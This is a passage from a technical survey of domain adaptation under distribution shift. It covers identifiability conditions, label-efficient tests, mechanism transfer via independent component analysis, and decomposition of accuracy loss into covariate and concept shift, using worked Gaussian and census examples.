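In the discrepancy approach, the learner can estimate the divergence and so refute a claim that it is small, but cannot estimate the joint error λ without target labels. Sicilia and colleagues remark that "most assumptions are untestable in practice" and that few papers test them even in research settings, where target labels are available. For such settings, they replace λ with the smallest sum of errors that a classifier in H can reach on the two labelled samples. The sum of any trained classifier's error rates on those samples is an upper limit on this number. Estimating the original λ would also require evidence that the classifier works on new data, which typically inflates the estimate.

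### Conditions that make a fit unique

Parametric methods avoid the tie on target D by assuming conditions under which only one fit exists. For the location-scale model, Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation Under Target and Conditional Shift*, and Gong and colleagues use linear independence. Let Δ₁ be the fitted distribution of class 1 minus its true target distribution, each multiplied by its class share, and define Δ₀ in the same way for class 0. A perfect match of the inputs establishes only that

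Δ₁ + Δ₀ = 0

The condition requires that Δ₁ and Δ₀, unless they are zero, are not multiples of each other. Nonzero errors then cannot cancel, so both must be zero and the fit is correct. If a learner fits "no change" to target D, class 1's error is the negative of class 0's, which is the cancellation the condition rules out.

When the model may move and stretch each class, the source classes must satisfy the condition after every allowed change. Normal distributions on a line never do, because we can always move and stretch one onto another, which is why target C had two perfect fits. If class 1 were bell-shaped and class 0 had a long tail on one side, no moving or stretching could turn one into the other. If the location-scale form is right, we can tell from the shapes of the source classes whether a swap is possible.

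Real matches are never perfect, and Gong and colleagues also bound the error that an imperfect match can leave. The bound depends on the angle between Δ₁ and Δ₀, treated as vectors of kernel features. Up to 90 degrees, the squared distance between the fitted and true joint distributions is at most the squared mismatch in the inputs. At 170 degrees, the squared distance can be up to 66 times the squared mismatch, and at 180 degrees, where the errors cancel, it has no upper bound.

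For the exponential tilt, Maity and colleagues use anchor sets. An anchor set for a class is a region of inputs where the source contains that class and no other. In such a region the sum over classes has a single term, so

log [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] = αₖ + θₖ·T(x)

The learner can estimate the left side from inputs, and a few points determine the intercept and slopes if T(x) varies in enough directions within the region. A swap would have to put class 0 where the source had only class 1. A tilt cannot do this because it multiplies the source density of class 0, which is zero there.

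The two-Gaussian example has no anchor sets, since both densities are positive everywhere. Maity and colleagues found in simulations that only extreme data violate the anchor set condition. In principle, though, an approximate anchor set helps only if we also limit how steep the slopes can be. At x = 3, class 1 is 403 times as dense as class 0, so a sample of ordinary size would rarely contain any class 0 points there. Yet the tilt e^(2x) multiplies the class 0 density by 403 there, and the swap still fits.

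Cheng and colleagues, whose tilt uses only group features x₁, need a milder condition. Within a group, their density ratio is an average of two unknown class weights, in proportions set by g, the source probability of class 1. If g varies with the other features, two different values of g give two equations for the two weights. In the cow and camel example, suppose one kind of photograph on grass has a source cow probability of 0.9 and a density ratio of 1.0, and another kind has 0.5 and 2.78. The straight line through these points gives the correct weights on grass, which are 5 for camels (g = 0) and 0.56 for cows (g = 1). A learner can check on source data that g varies. The method excludes the swap by assuming that the other features keep their distribution within each group and class.

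Kirchmeyer and colleagues instead assume that pairing each source class with its own counterpart in the target gives a smaller total distance than any other pairing. If the target classes are also linearly independent and two further conditions hold, their solution is unique. The assumption holds on target C, where the correct pairing has a total distance of 2 and the swapped pairing has 4. It fails on target D, where the correct pairing has a total distance of 4 and the swapped pairing has 0.

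These conditions guarantee a unique answer if the assumed form is right, but they don't test whether it is right. If two classes really had swapped places, "no change" would fit the unlabelled data perfectly, and a method that relied on any of these conditions would return that answer without warning.

### What a few target labels buy

A learner needs the fewest labels when an assumption has already narrowed the possible targets to two. Suppose it knows that the target is either unchanged or target D. It can label a few target inputs and count how often the source rule is right. A majority vote picks the correct target 96.9% of the time with five labels and 99.3% with nine.

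Testing covariate shift in general requires labelled data from both domains. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison of p(y|x) between two labelled samples, which is closely connected to testing whether the label is independent of the domain given x. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) points out that such tests are still difficult with many input variables, because few examples from the two domains then have similar inputs.

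*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a less demanding test. The test reduces each labelled example to one score, such as the size of the prediction error, and weights the source scores by the density ratio. If covariate shift holds and the ratio is correct, the weighted source scores have the same distribution as the target scores. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A rejection means that covariate shift fails or the ratio is wrong. A pass does not prove that covariate shift holds or that the ratio is correct, because p(y|x) can change without changing the distribution of the scores. When source data are plentiful, the number of target labels limits the test's power.

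On target B, the test's result depends on the choice of score. If the score is whether the source rule makes a mistake, the weighted source predicts an error of 15.9%, which matches the target error, so the test cannot detect that covariate shift is false. If the score is the label itself, the weighted source predicts that 72% of the target belongs to class 1, but the true share is 90%. With 50 target labels, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the test would usually reject covariate shift.

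#### Labels for every class

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) counts the labels needed for a stricter goal. A prediction set lists the plausible labels for an input, and the goal is for it to include the true label for at least 90% of the inputs in every class. A classifier gives each candidate label a score, and the set includes the label if its score is below the threshold for that class.

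They first prove that unlabelled data cannot set these thresholds well under an unrestricted shift. Two targets can have the same inputs even though a class occurs only where the classifier scores it as plausible in the first, and also in a region where the classifier scores it as implausible in the second. A method without target labels produces the same sets for both, so if it covers the class in the second target, it includes the label unnecessarily in the first. A method could always be valid by listing every label, but its sets would then be useless.

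With K classes and a tolerated error of ε in each threshold, the required number of target labels is of order

K · log K / ε²

when the learner collects a fixed number per class. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number. The factor log K is the price of getting all the thresholds right at once.

On NTU-60, a collection of recordings of 60 human actions, Han and colleagues calibrated a classifier for people who were not in the source data. They needed at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, to guarantee with 95% confidence that all 60 classes met the 90% target while keeping every threshold finite. A class with an infinite threshold appears in every prediction set. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, which does not guarantee that all classes meet the target together. With 149 labels per class, they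 were 2.3 times as large.

Calibrating on a few target labels can work worse than using none. With 19 target labels per class, ordinary calibration covered the weakest tenth of the classes 75.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for thresholds set on source labels. It overtook the source thresholds at about 42 labels per class. The learner needs even more labels if some classes are rare and it has to label inputs as they arrive. In a simulation, each of 345 classes needed 91 labels. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 random inputs left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

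#### Adding unlabelled data to a test

When labels are scarce, plentiful unlabelled inputs can strengthen a test, although using them brings back an assumption about the shift. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, describe the test as a series of bets against a hypothesis, starting with a stake of 1. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the probability that the stake ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, so the test rejects the hypothesis when the stake passes 20. At each step, they fit a model to a new batch of labelled data, predict labels for a batch of unlabelled inputs, and bet on the predictions. They set the odds by repeating the procedure on datasets drawn under the hypothesis.

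A wrong assumption makes the test invalid, while poor predictions only weaken it. The test for a change in class shares assumes label shift. Under that assumption, the inputs are a mixture of fixed class distributions, so a change in p(x) must come from a change in the shares. On target C, this test would eventually reject a true hypothesis, because the inputs have moved while the shares are still equal. The test for a change in the labelling rule assumes that p(x) has not changed, a condition that target D meets exactly.

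In the simulations, inputs and labels were both binary, and each step supplied 15 labelled examples and either 30 or 135 unlabelled inputs. The tests had to detect a rise in class 1's share from 50% to 52% within 500 steps. Adding the new bets to existing tests helped most when inputs and labels were weakly correlated (0.3) and each step had 30 unlabelled inputs. When the correlation was strong and there were many unlabelled inputs, a direct test of the inputs was already powerful.

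Tenzer and colleagues also tested whether one small language model answers mathematics questions more accurately than another, using 10 labelled answers and 10 or 60 unlabelled ones per step. For the unlabelled answers, x was whether the model agreed with a third model, the judge. Label shift then requires the judge to be equally reliable for both models, which is doubtful because the judge and one of the two models both derive from Qwen2.5 and may share mistakes. They did check how often their test rejected a true hypothesis in this setting.

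#### Measuring the shift instead of testing for it

Chen and Xia define covariate shift and concept shift using matched pairs of inputs, and estimate the size of each separately. Estimating covariate shift requires no labels, but the obvious estimate is much too large when there are many input variables, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. With 20 variables, halving this spurious distance takes about a million times as much data. To correct the distance between domains, they split each domain's sample in half and use the distance between the halves.

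Estimating the concept part requires target labels. The estimate converges quickly as the sample grows, but label noise biases it upward, and more data does not remove that bias. In two large samples from the unchanged two-Gaussian source, neighbouring inputs have different labels about 22% of the time, so the estimate would be about 0.22 even with no concept shift. On target D it would be about 0.78, and 20 target labels matched to plentiful source data would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases. A small change in the labelling rule would be much harder to distinguish from noise.

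Chen and Xia also tried the estimates on learned features. On coloured handwritten digits, with 128 features, their error bound followed the test error closely during training. On PACS, a set of 9,991 images of objects in different styles, they used 2,048 features, and the bound was looser but still followed the trend in test error. These experiments used labelled data from the test domain throughout, so they do not show how few labels the method needs.

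### What causal direction can replace

Without target labels, the choice between shift assumptions has to rest on knowledge of how the data arise. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) credits Schölkopf and colleagues with the observation that covariate shift fits problems where the inputs cause the label, while label shift fits problems where the label causes the inputs.

The argument assumes that the process generating a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. If x causes y, then p(x) contains no information about p(y|x). If the labelling rule changes, Gong and colleagues see little hope of correcting for the change using target inputs, except in special cases such as random label flips. If y causes x, the independent parts are p(y) and p(x|y). The target inputs depend on both, so a change in either alters p(x), which gives the learner some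 information about the change.

A learner can therefore use causal direction to judge whether matching the inputs is sensible. For linear causal models, *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (2020) shows that a popular method, which matches the two domains' features, is guaranteed a low target error if the label causes the inputs and the class shares have not changed. If the shares have changed, or if some or all of the inputs cause the label, the method does no better than training on the source alone.

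The common-constant correction from the section on parametric shift follows the same pattern. It worked perfectly on target C, where the label can be the cause and the shares are equal, but did harm on target B, where the shares change, and on target A, where the labelling rule is stable, as it would be if x caused y.

Knowing that the label causes the inputs does not exclude a swap, though. In target D, each class could now produce the values that the other used to produce. Excluding this requires knowing how the label affects the inputs. If x is a blood marker and doctors know that the disease raises it in every population, class 1 must have the higher average in the target too. On target C, this leaves only the fit that moves both classes up by 1. The claim about the marker then replaces the nine labels, though collecting them would be an easy way to check the claim.

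## Different-looking distributions with a shared mechanism

The process that produces the data, such as a disease raising a blood marker, can stay the same even when the distributions look very different. Some changes in the distributions violate all three transfer assumptions, even though the source data still contain useful information about the target.

### One equation, two distributions

Teshima and colleagues give a small example with a numerical label. Two independent quantities, S₁ and S₂, produce each data point:

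X = S₁, Y = S₁ + S₂

If the distribution of the noise S₂ changes from one peak to two, p(y|x) does too, although the equations stay the same.

Suppose S₁ comes from N(0,1) in both domains. S₂ comes from N(0,1) in the source and from an equal mixture of N(0,1) and N(6,1) in the target. The best predictor under squared loss is y = x in the source and y = x + 3 in the target.

The covariate shift assumption fails here because p(y|x) has changed. The discrepancy is zero because the inputs have the same distribution, but no single predictor is close to the best in both domains. The best compromise, y = x + 1.5, has a mean squared error 2.25 above the minimum in each. A location-scale change can't turn one peak into two. An exponential tilt could, but only if its features included log(1 + e^(6(y−x)−18)), which is an unlikely choice.

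Unlabelled target inputs don't help either, because their distribution hasn't changed. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) found in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* that when the inputs cause the label, source data help only if p(y|x) is unchanged. But their model has no other connection between the two domains. Here the domains share an equation, and a few labelled target points are enough to use it.

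If we know the equation, we can recover the components of any labelled point as S₁ = x and S₂ = y − x. For example, the points (1, 2) and (3, 9) have components (1, 1) and (3, 6). Because S₁ and S₂ are independent, the target could equally well have combined them as (1, 6) and (3, 1), which gives two new data points, (1, 7) and (3, 4).

Six labelled target points give 36 combinations of S₁ and S₂ values. A least-squares line fitted to all 36 has a slope of exactly 1, because each value of S₁ occurs with each value of S₂. The slope of a line fitted to the original six points varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 1.8.

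| Predictor | Expected squared error on the target |
|---|---|
| Best source predictor | 19.0 |
| Line through six target points | 15.6 |
| Line through 36 recombined points | 11.7 |
| Best possible | 10.0 |

### Mechanism transfer

Teshima and colleagues turn this idea into a general method for regression, which they call mechanism transfer. They assume that one smooth, invertible function f generates the data in every domain:

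(x, y) = f(s₁, …, s_D)

D is the number of variables, including the label. The components s₁ to s_D are independent, and their distributions can change between domains in any way. In medicine, f might be the way a disease develops, which could be the same in two regions with very different lifestyles.

The learner doesn't know f, but it has several labelled sources and a few labelled target points. It proceeds in three steps.

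1. It estimates f from the sources by nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering independent quantities from a mixture of them. A network sees a data point paired with the number k of a source domain and has to decide whether the point came from that domain. Its score must have the form Σ ψ_d(ŝ_d, k), where ŝ₁ to ŝ_D are the estimated components. The densities of independent components multiply, so their logarithms add up, and a sum of this form can fit well if the estimate separates the components.
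2. It applies the inverse of the estimated f to the labelled target points and forms every combination of the resulting component values. With n points, there are n^D combinations.
3. It applies the estimated f to each combination and trains a predictor on the synthetic data.

The first step can recover a component only up to an invertible transformation, so it might find s³ instead of s. This does no harm, because the second step swaps values within a component and the third step reverses the transformation. The method also doesn't need to identify which variable causes which.

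### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers the ideal case, where the learner knows f exactly. The average loss of any fixed predictor over the recombined points is then an unbiased estimate of the target risk, and no other unbiased estimator has lower variance. Both results hold whatever the distributions of the components.

How much recombining helps depends on the predictor. Suppose S₁ and S₂ both come from N(0,1) and a predictor always outputs 0. With six target points, its average squared loss has a variance of 1.33, and recombining lowers that variance to 0.78. For the predictor y = x, recombining changes nothing, because the loss depends only on S₂. The benefit comes from estimating the losses of bad predictors more accurately, which makes the learner less likely to choose one.

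The second theorem covers the case where f is estimated. It bounds the excess risk, which is the target risk of the chosen predictor minus that of the best predictor in its class. Apart from smaller terms, the bound is the sum of the error in f (in both its values and its slopes), a term for the richness of the predictor class, and a term for chance. More target points reduce the last two terms but not the first, so the bound stays large if f is badly estimated, however much target data there is.

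Recombining reduces the part of the error bound that comes from the richness of the function class. For functions with bounded slope and four variables, the bound on this part falls as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/6), where n is the number of target points, so halving it takes eight times as many points instead of 64 times. However, with six target points, a loss of at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the allowance for chance alone is about 4.4, which is more than the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore explains where the gain comes from but guarantees nothing at the sample sizes the method is meant for.

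### Petrol consumption in 18 countries

Teshima and colleagues tested the method on petrol consumption in 18 OECD countries over 19 years. The task was to predict consumption per car from income per person, the petrol price and the number of cars per person, all on a logarithmic scale. They used each country in turn as the target and the other 17 as the sources. The learner had six labelled points from the target country and was tested on the rest. They repeated this ten times with different splits.

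Mechanism transfer had the best average score in 10 of the 18 countries, and in 12 it beat training on only the six target points. The table gives the mean squared error for three countries, divided by a reference error obtained by predicting each target point from all the others.

| Target country | Six target points only | Sources only | Mechanism transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.98 | 21.53 | 1.60 |
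| Germany | 16.99 | 229.65 | 6.71 |
| Ireland | 3.05 | 135.57 | 4.35 |

Even the large gains are uncertain. Germany's 16.99 has a standard error of 8.04, and the United States' 4.98 has a standard error of 1.96. Teshima and colleagues suspect that the true f for Ireland and Italy differs from the other countries'. In the Netherlands, Norway and Japan, using the other countries' data worked better, so there was little need to estimate f. Teshima and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to decide when to fall back on a simpler method.

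The experiment also departs from the theory in two ways. It treats yearly observations as independent, although income and car ownership usually follow trends. It also uses the six target points to decide when to stop training the estimate of f, but the second theorem requires that estimate to be independent of the target sample.

Importance weighting and discrepancy minimisation did far worse, with scores above 460 and 300 respectively for the United States. The test is not a fair one for either method, because both are designed for plentiful unlabelled target inputs and this experiment provided only six. Teshima and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not a ranking of methods.

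### When the sources do not determine the function

A single source can't determine a nonlinear f, because many different functions produce the same data from independent components. Restoring identifiability requires extra structure, according to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026).

The problem already appears in the additive example. If S₁ and S₂ are independent and both come from N(0,1), rotating the pair by any angle gives another independent pair with the same distribution, so every rotation fits the source data equally well. If the learner picks a function that is off by 22.5 degrees in one direction, the slope of the line through the recombined points on the two-peaked target approaches 0.31 instead of 1 as the number of target points grows. A second source in which S₂ has variance 4 would rule out this rotation, because the rotated quantities would be correlated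 there.

For a general nonlinear f, Teshima and colleagues rely on a condition that requires at least 2D + 1 sources, where D is the number of variables. The component distributions must also differ enough between sources, which is hard to confirm from data. The petrol data have four variables, so they need nine sources, and 17 were available. A medical record with 100 variables would need 201 hospitals. Teshima and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not known to be necessary. If f is linear and the components aren't normal, one source can be enough, and their theorems still apply.

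*Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023) requires fewer domains than earlier work because it identifies groups of components instead of single ones. In its simulations, the recovery of single components levelled off only beyond five domains, but prediction accuracy was stable beyond three. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) adds the assumption that each observed variable depends on only some of the components.

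*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that two additional domains can be enough to identify which variables cause which, however many variables there are, if the noise is normal and its variances differ sufficiently between domains. But the causal graph depends only on which of the function's derivatives are zero, while mechanism transfer requires the function itself at every point. Montagna notes that the number of domains needed to recover a general function usually grows in proportion to the number of variables.

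Even with enough sources, each has limited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the original theory behind the first step guarantees recovery only as the sample grows without limit. That theory therefore can't be used to estimate the error in f after training on 17 countries with 19 observations each.

### When some of the mechanisms change

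The function f describes how every variable arises, so a policy that changes how even one of them arises breaks the assumption that domains share f. If two hospitals treat the same disease by different rules, the link between symptoms and outcomes differs even if the biology is the same. Teshima and colleagues suggest looking for data from places with the same rules, such as hospitals in one group. They leave partly shared mechanisms to future work.

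Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, require the domains to share only some mechanisms, which can act on different variables in each domain. In their first example, all variables are digits from 0 to 9. The source label is X₁ − X₂ plus noise, and the target label is X₃ − X₂ plus noise, both modulo 10. No subset of the inputs predicts the label in the same way in both domains, but the same noisy subtraction produces both labels. A learner that knows the mechanism is shared, and knows which inputs matter in each domain, can learn noisy subtraction from the source and apply it to X₃ and X₂ without any target labels.

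A learner without this knowledge can build many candidate predictors from source mechanisms and use a few target labels to choose among them. The number of labels needed grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of steps in the target's process. In one experiment, the learner combined maximum, minimum and subtraction into a procedure for finding greatest common divisors, with nearly the best possible accuracy. Source data don't help if the mechanism that directly produces the label has changed and the source contains nothing to rebuild it from. The theory also requires discrete variables, no hidden common causes, and a positive probability for every combination of values.

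Other recent methods assume that only a few mechanisms change. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses a prior that favours few changes and models each altered mechanism as an exponential tilt of the original. In one of Ha and Chen's linear models, a few causal links between the inputs change, so only some regression coefficients differ between source and target. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) starts from a list of linear models that may hold in every domain and uses target labels to rely less on the assumption that they do. It finds that sampling error in both domains affects how much the list helps.

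Ng and colleagues go furthest, allowing every mechanism to change and requiring no target labels. They assume that hidden variables generate each image, and separate these into causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects. In a picture of a horse, the saddle would be an effect. Without a fixed function, the method has to estimate how the effects depend on the label in the target. To do this, they assume a form of parametric shift, in which only a finite number of parameters vary across domains.

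It also requires more domains. With n hidden variables and m links between them, it needs 2n + m + 1, so ten variables with 15 links would need 36. The two image benchmarks in the experiments have three source domains each, too few for even two hidden variables. The method beat the strongest competitor on one of them by about one percentage point on average, but the theorem can't explain that result.

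### Hidden common causes

Mechanism transfer also assumes that the learner observes every relevant variable. If something unrecorded affects both S₁ and S₂, they are no longer independent, and recombining them produces points that would rarely or never occur in the target. For example, if S₁ and S₂ have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 in the target, the true slope of y on x is 1.5, but the recombined data always give 1. Once the learner has enough original target points, it would do better to use those instead.

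A change in the hidden cause is a problem for other assumptions too. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that it can change p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) all at once. In the paper's example, y rises with x within every domain, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward because the domains with higher x have lower y for a hidden reason.

They measured all four kinds of change in eight tabular datasets, including hospital readmission and food stamps. Every dataset showed all four, which they took as a sign of hidden common causes. This is weak evidence, because a change in several mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Some of the estimates also can't be right. The changes in p(x) and p(y|x) should add up to the same total as the changes in p(y) and p(x|y), but for hospital readmission the totals are 2.13 and 0.18.

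Their practical advice, to add proxies for the hidden cause, is easier to support. A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden cause, as a postcode does about local living conditions. In simulations with a known hidden cause, adding proxies reduced the prediction error. Similarly, in the earlier example of a clinic that sees only patients with a risk factor, recording the risk factor removed the concept shift.

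Earlier methods can correct for the hidden cause exactly only if the proxies are informative enough. For discrete variables, this means that the table of proxy probabilities for each value of the hidden cause must be invertible, like the confusion matrix under label shift. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) weakens this requirement and still obtains a unique predictor by using differences in the distribution of the hidden cause across several sources. The predictor had lower error than existing methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

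## Which kinds of change occur in real data

Reddy and colleagues found all four kinds of change in every table they examined, but a change matters to users only if it makes the model worse. If a hospital's model has lost ten points of accuracy, the hospital needs to know how many come from a different mix of patients and how many from a changed relationship between patients' records and disease.

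### Splitting a drop in performance

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a method for this split. It needs labelled examples from both domains, but far fewer target labels than training a new model would take. The labelling rules can only be compared at inputs that both domains contain, so the method uses a shared input distribution, with density proportional to

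pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / [pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)]

This is high where both domains have many inputs and near zero where either has few. The method then goes from the source error to the target error in three steps.

1. Keep the source's labelling rule and change the inputs from the source distribution to the shared one. The error rises if the familiar inputs that become more common are the harder ones.
2. Keep the shared inputs and change to the target's labelling rule. This step measures concept shift.
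3. Keep the target's labelling rule and change from the shared inputs to the target's. The error rises if the model does badly on inputs that the source rarely or never contained.

Suppose 80% of people in the source are young and 20% are old, and the target has the opposite mix. A model errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old in the source, and on 15% and 40% in the target. Its overall error is then 14% in the source and 35% in the target, a rise of 21 points. The shared distribution has equal numbers of young and old, so the model's error on it is 20% with the source's labelling rule and 27.5% with the target's. Moving from the source mix to the shared mix therefore adds 6 points, changing the labelling rule adds 7.5, and moving from the shared mix to the target mix adds another 7.5. The change in labelling rule is the concept shift, and it accounts for 36% of the rise.

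That percentage depends partly on the choice of shared distribution. The same change in the labelling rule would account for 6 points of the drop with the source's age mix and 9 points with the target's, so the share could be anywhere from 29% to 43%. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little. They also consider the division between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary.

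Nobody can collect data from the shared distribution directly, so the method weights the existing examples. It trains a classifier on equal numbers of inputs from each domain to tell the two apart. A source example's weight is the probability the classifier assigns to the target domain, and a target example's weight is the probability it assigns to the source domain. These weights never exceed 1, which avoids the extreme values that make importance weighting unstable. But if the classifier separates the domains perfectly, there are no shared inputs to compare.

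The two input terms can require different remedies. Cai and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether people have a job, using only people aged 25 or under. On the general population, most of the loss came from the third step, so the model needed data on older people. Training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a second version, the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, and more of the loss came from the first step. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

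The method explains a change in one model's error, and that error can stay the same when the labelling rule changes. On target B of the two-Gaussian example, the source rule has the same 15.9% error as in the source, because concept shift adds about 4 points and the two input terms together remove the same amount. On target C, concept shift adds nearly 12 points and the input terms remove between 1 and 2, so concept shift accounts for more than 100% of the rise.

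### Concept shift in census and traffic data

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this method to tabular data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Three of their five datasets come from US census surveys, and the tasks are to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, has recently moved house or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of traffic accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts more than half an hour. In most cases, the source is one state or city and the targets are other states or cities.

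The table lists the seven transfers examined most closely. The last column, R², measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across thousands of trained models. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task and transfer | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
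| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last transfer artificially, by sampling Californians according to age, because the comparison over time was the only natural shift in which they found that changes in the inputs had a large effect. When concept shift was strong, a model's accuracy on the source was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the target.

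Among pairs of domains where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. The paper's introduction gives what appears to be the first figure as 80%. The number of pairs is also unclear. The paper gives it as 169, but this is also the total number of pairs in the chosen settings, including those with smaller losses. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169. Both would fit 47 pairs, with counts of 41 and 33, so they may be based on a much smaller sample.

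In August 2025, Liu and colleagues revised the study to cover eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 model configurations. Concept shift was still the most common kind.

These results don't give a general rate for tabular data. In the 2023 version, 150 of the 169 pairs came from the three census tasks, each with one source state and 50 targets. Pairs with the same source are not independent, because a source state with an unusual economy would affect all 50 pairs.

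Liu and colleagues also took five older, widely used tabular datasets, trained models on the largest demographic group in each, and tested them on the smallest. They measured relative regret, which is the source model's target error divided by the lowest target error that the same kind of model can reach, minus 1. It was small in all five datasets, which suggests that the labelling rule carried over well between the groups, so these benchmarks would have led to a different conclusion. Relative regret can also reveal a change that leaves the error rate unchanged. On target B, it is about 1.3, because the source rule errs on 15.9% of inputs and the lowest possible error is 7.0%.

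### How an unrecorded variable causes concept shift

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out so much. Suppose people with identical records belong to two hidden groups, and 60% of the first group and 30% of the second have a job. If these rates are the same everywhere but the mix of groups varies from place to place, the employment rate among people with identical records will vary too.

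- If 80% belong to the first group, the employment rate for this record is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.
- If 20% belong to the first group, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%.

The labelling rule for the record has changed by 18 points, although neither group's rate has changed. This change equals the 30-point difference between the groups' rates multiplied by the 0.6 change in the mix. A hidden variable therefore leaves the labelling rule unchanged if, among people with the same record, it either makes no difference to the label or has the same mix in both domains.

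A model trained on the source, where 54% of people with this record have a job, predicts a job for all of them. It is wrong for 46% of them in the source and 64% in the target. If the table also recorded the group, the model would predict a job for the first group and no job for the second. Its error would then be 38% in the source and 32% in the target, and training it would require no target labels.

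Cai and colleagues reproduced this effect with real data by leaving education out of a model trained on data from West Virginia. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to concept shift. When they added education to the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

To find the variable missing in the transfer from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues trained one model on each domain, weighted both towards the shared inputs, and used a small decision tree to identify where the models disagreed most. They disagreed most about college-educated people in fields such as management, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added a variable for English proficiency from the census survey. Accuracy in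 Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the accuracy loss relative to California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota, so English proficiency was evidently not the missing variable there.

The variable can be as simple as location. *Week 2* (2025), a lecture on distribution shift, compares average rents for a one-bedroom flat, which were $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A table of flats that omits location could contain identical records with very different rents.

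Missing variables also complicate the advice to rely on causes. If a table records all the direct causes of a label, and the mechanism that produces the label is stable, a model that uses only those causes should transfer well. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested this on tabular data and found no practical way to use causal methods to improve accuracy in new domains. Across its 16 tasks, models that used every available variable did better than those restricted to causal ones, in both the source domain and new ones. The study concludes that the theory's assumptions probably don't hold in such tables, but does not reject the theory itself. Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden common causes. A variable that doesn't cause the label can still be a proxy for one of these causes, so removing it can make the model worse.

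### What robust training achieves

A model's builders may not know which variable is missing or which domain comes next. Distributionally robust optimisation is meant for this situation, and it minimises the error on the worst distribution within some distance of the source. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of it with ordinary models and with methods that rebalance groups or enforce fairness constraints. They tested 22 methods in all, with 200 configurations of each method for each pair of domains.

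No method was reliably the best. The distributionally robust methods did well in three of the seven transfers and poorly in the others, and their results depended heavily on their settings. Rebalancing and fairness methods did about as well as XGBoost, the ordinary tree-based model they started from. Tree-based models were among the most accurate on the target in six of the seven transfers, but they lost as much accuracy from source to target as other models did, so their advantage seems to come from fitting the source better. Robust methods also did no better than ordinary ones in the 2025 revision.

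Namkoong analyses 10,000 distributionally robust models in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* (2024) to find which design choices matter. The type of model, such as a tree or a neural network, had a much larger effect than the set of distributions it guarded against. The worst-case distributions didn't resemble the real targets. A robust model trained on California had lower accuracy on its own worst case than in any real state. Training tree-based models on such a worst case improved their accuracy in the worst state, but their accuracy across the states fell a lot.

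A few labels from the target were more useful. Choosing each method's settings by target accuracy instead of source accuracy substantially improved the robust and tree-based methods. For the transfer to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues also added 250 labelled examples to the training data, chosen either at random or only from the group where the two labelling rules differed most. Accuracy was higher when the examples came only from that group. This fits the arithmetic above, since labels are most informative where the rule has changed, but finding that group already required labelled data from Puerto Rico.

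### Evidence from repeated experiments

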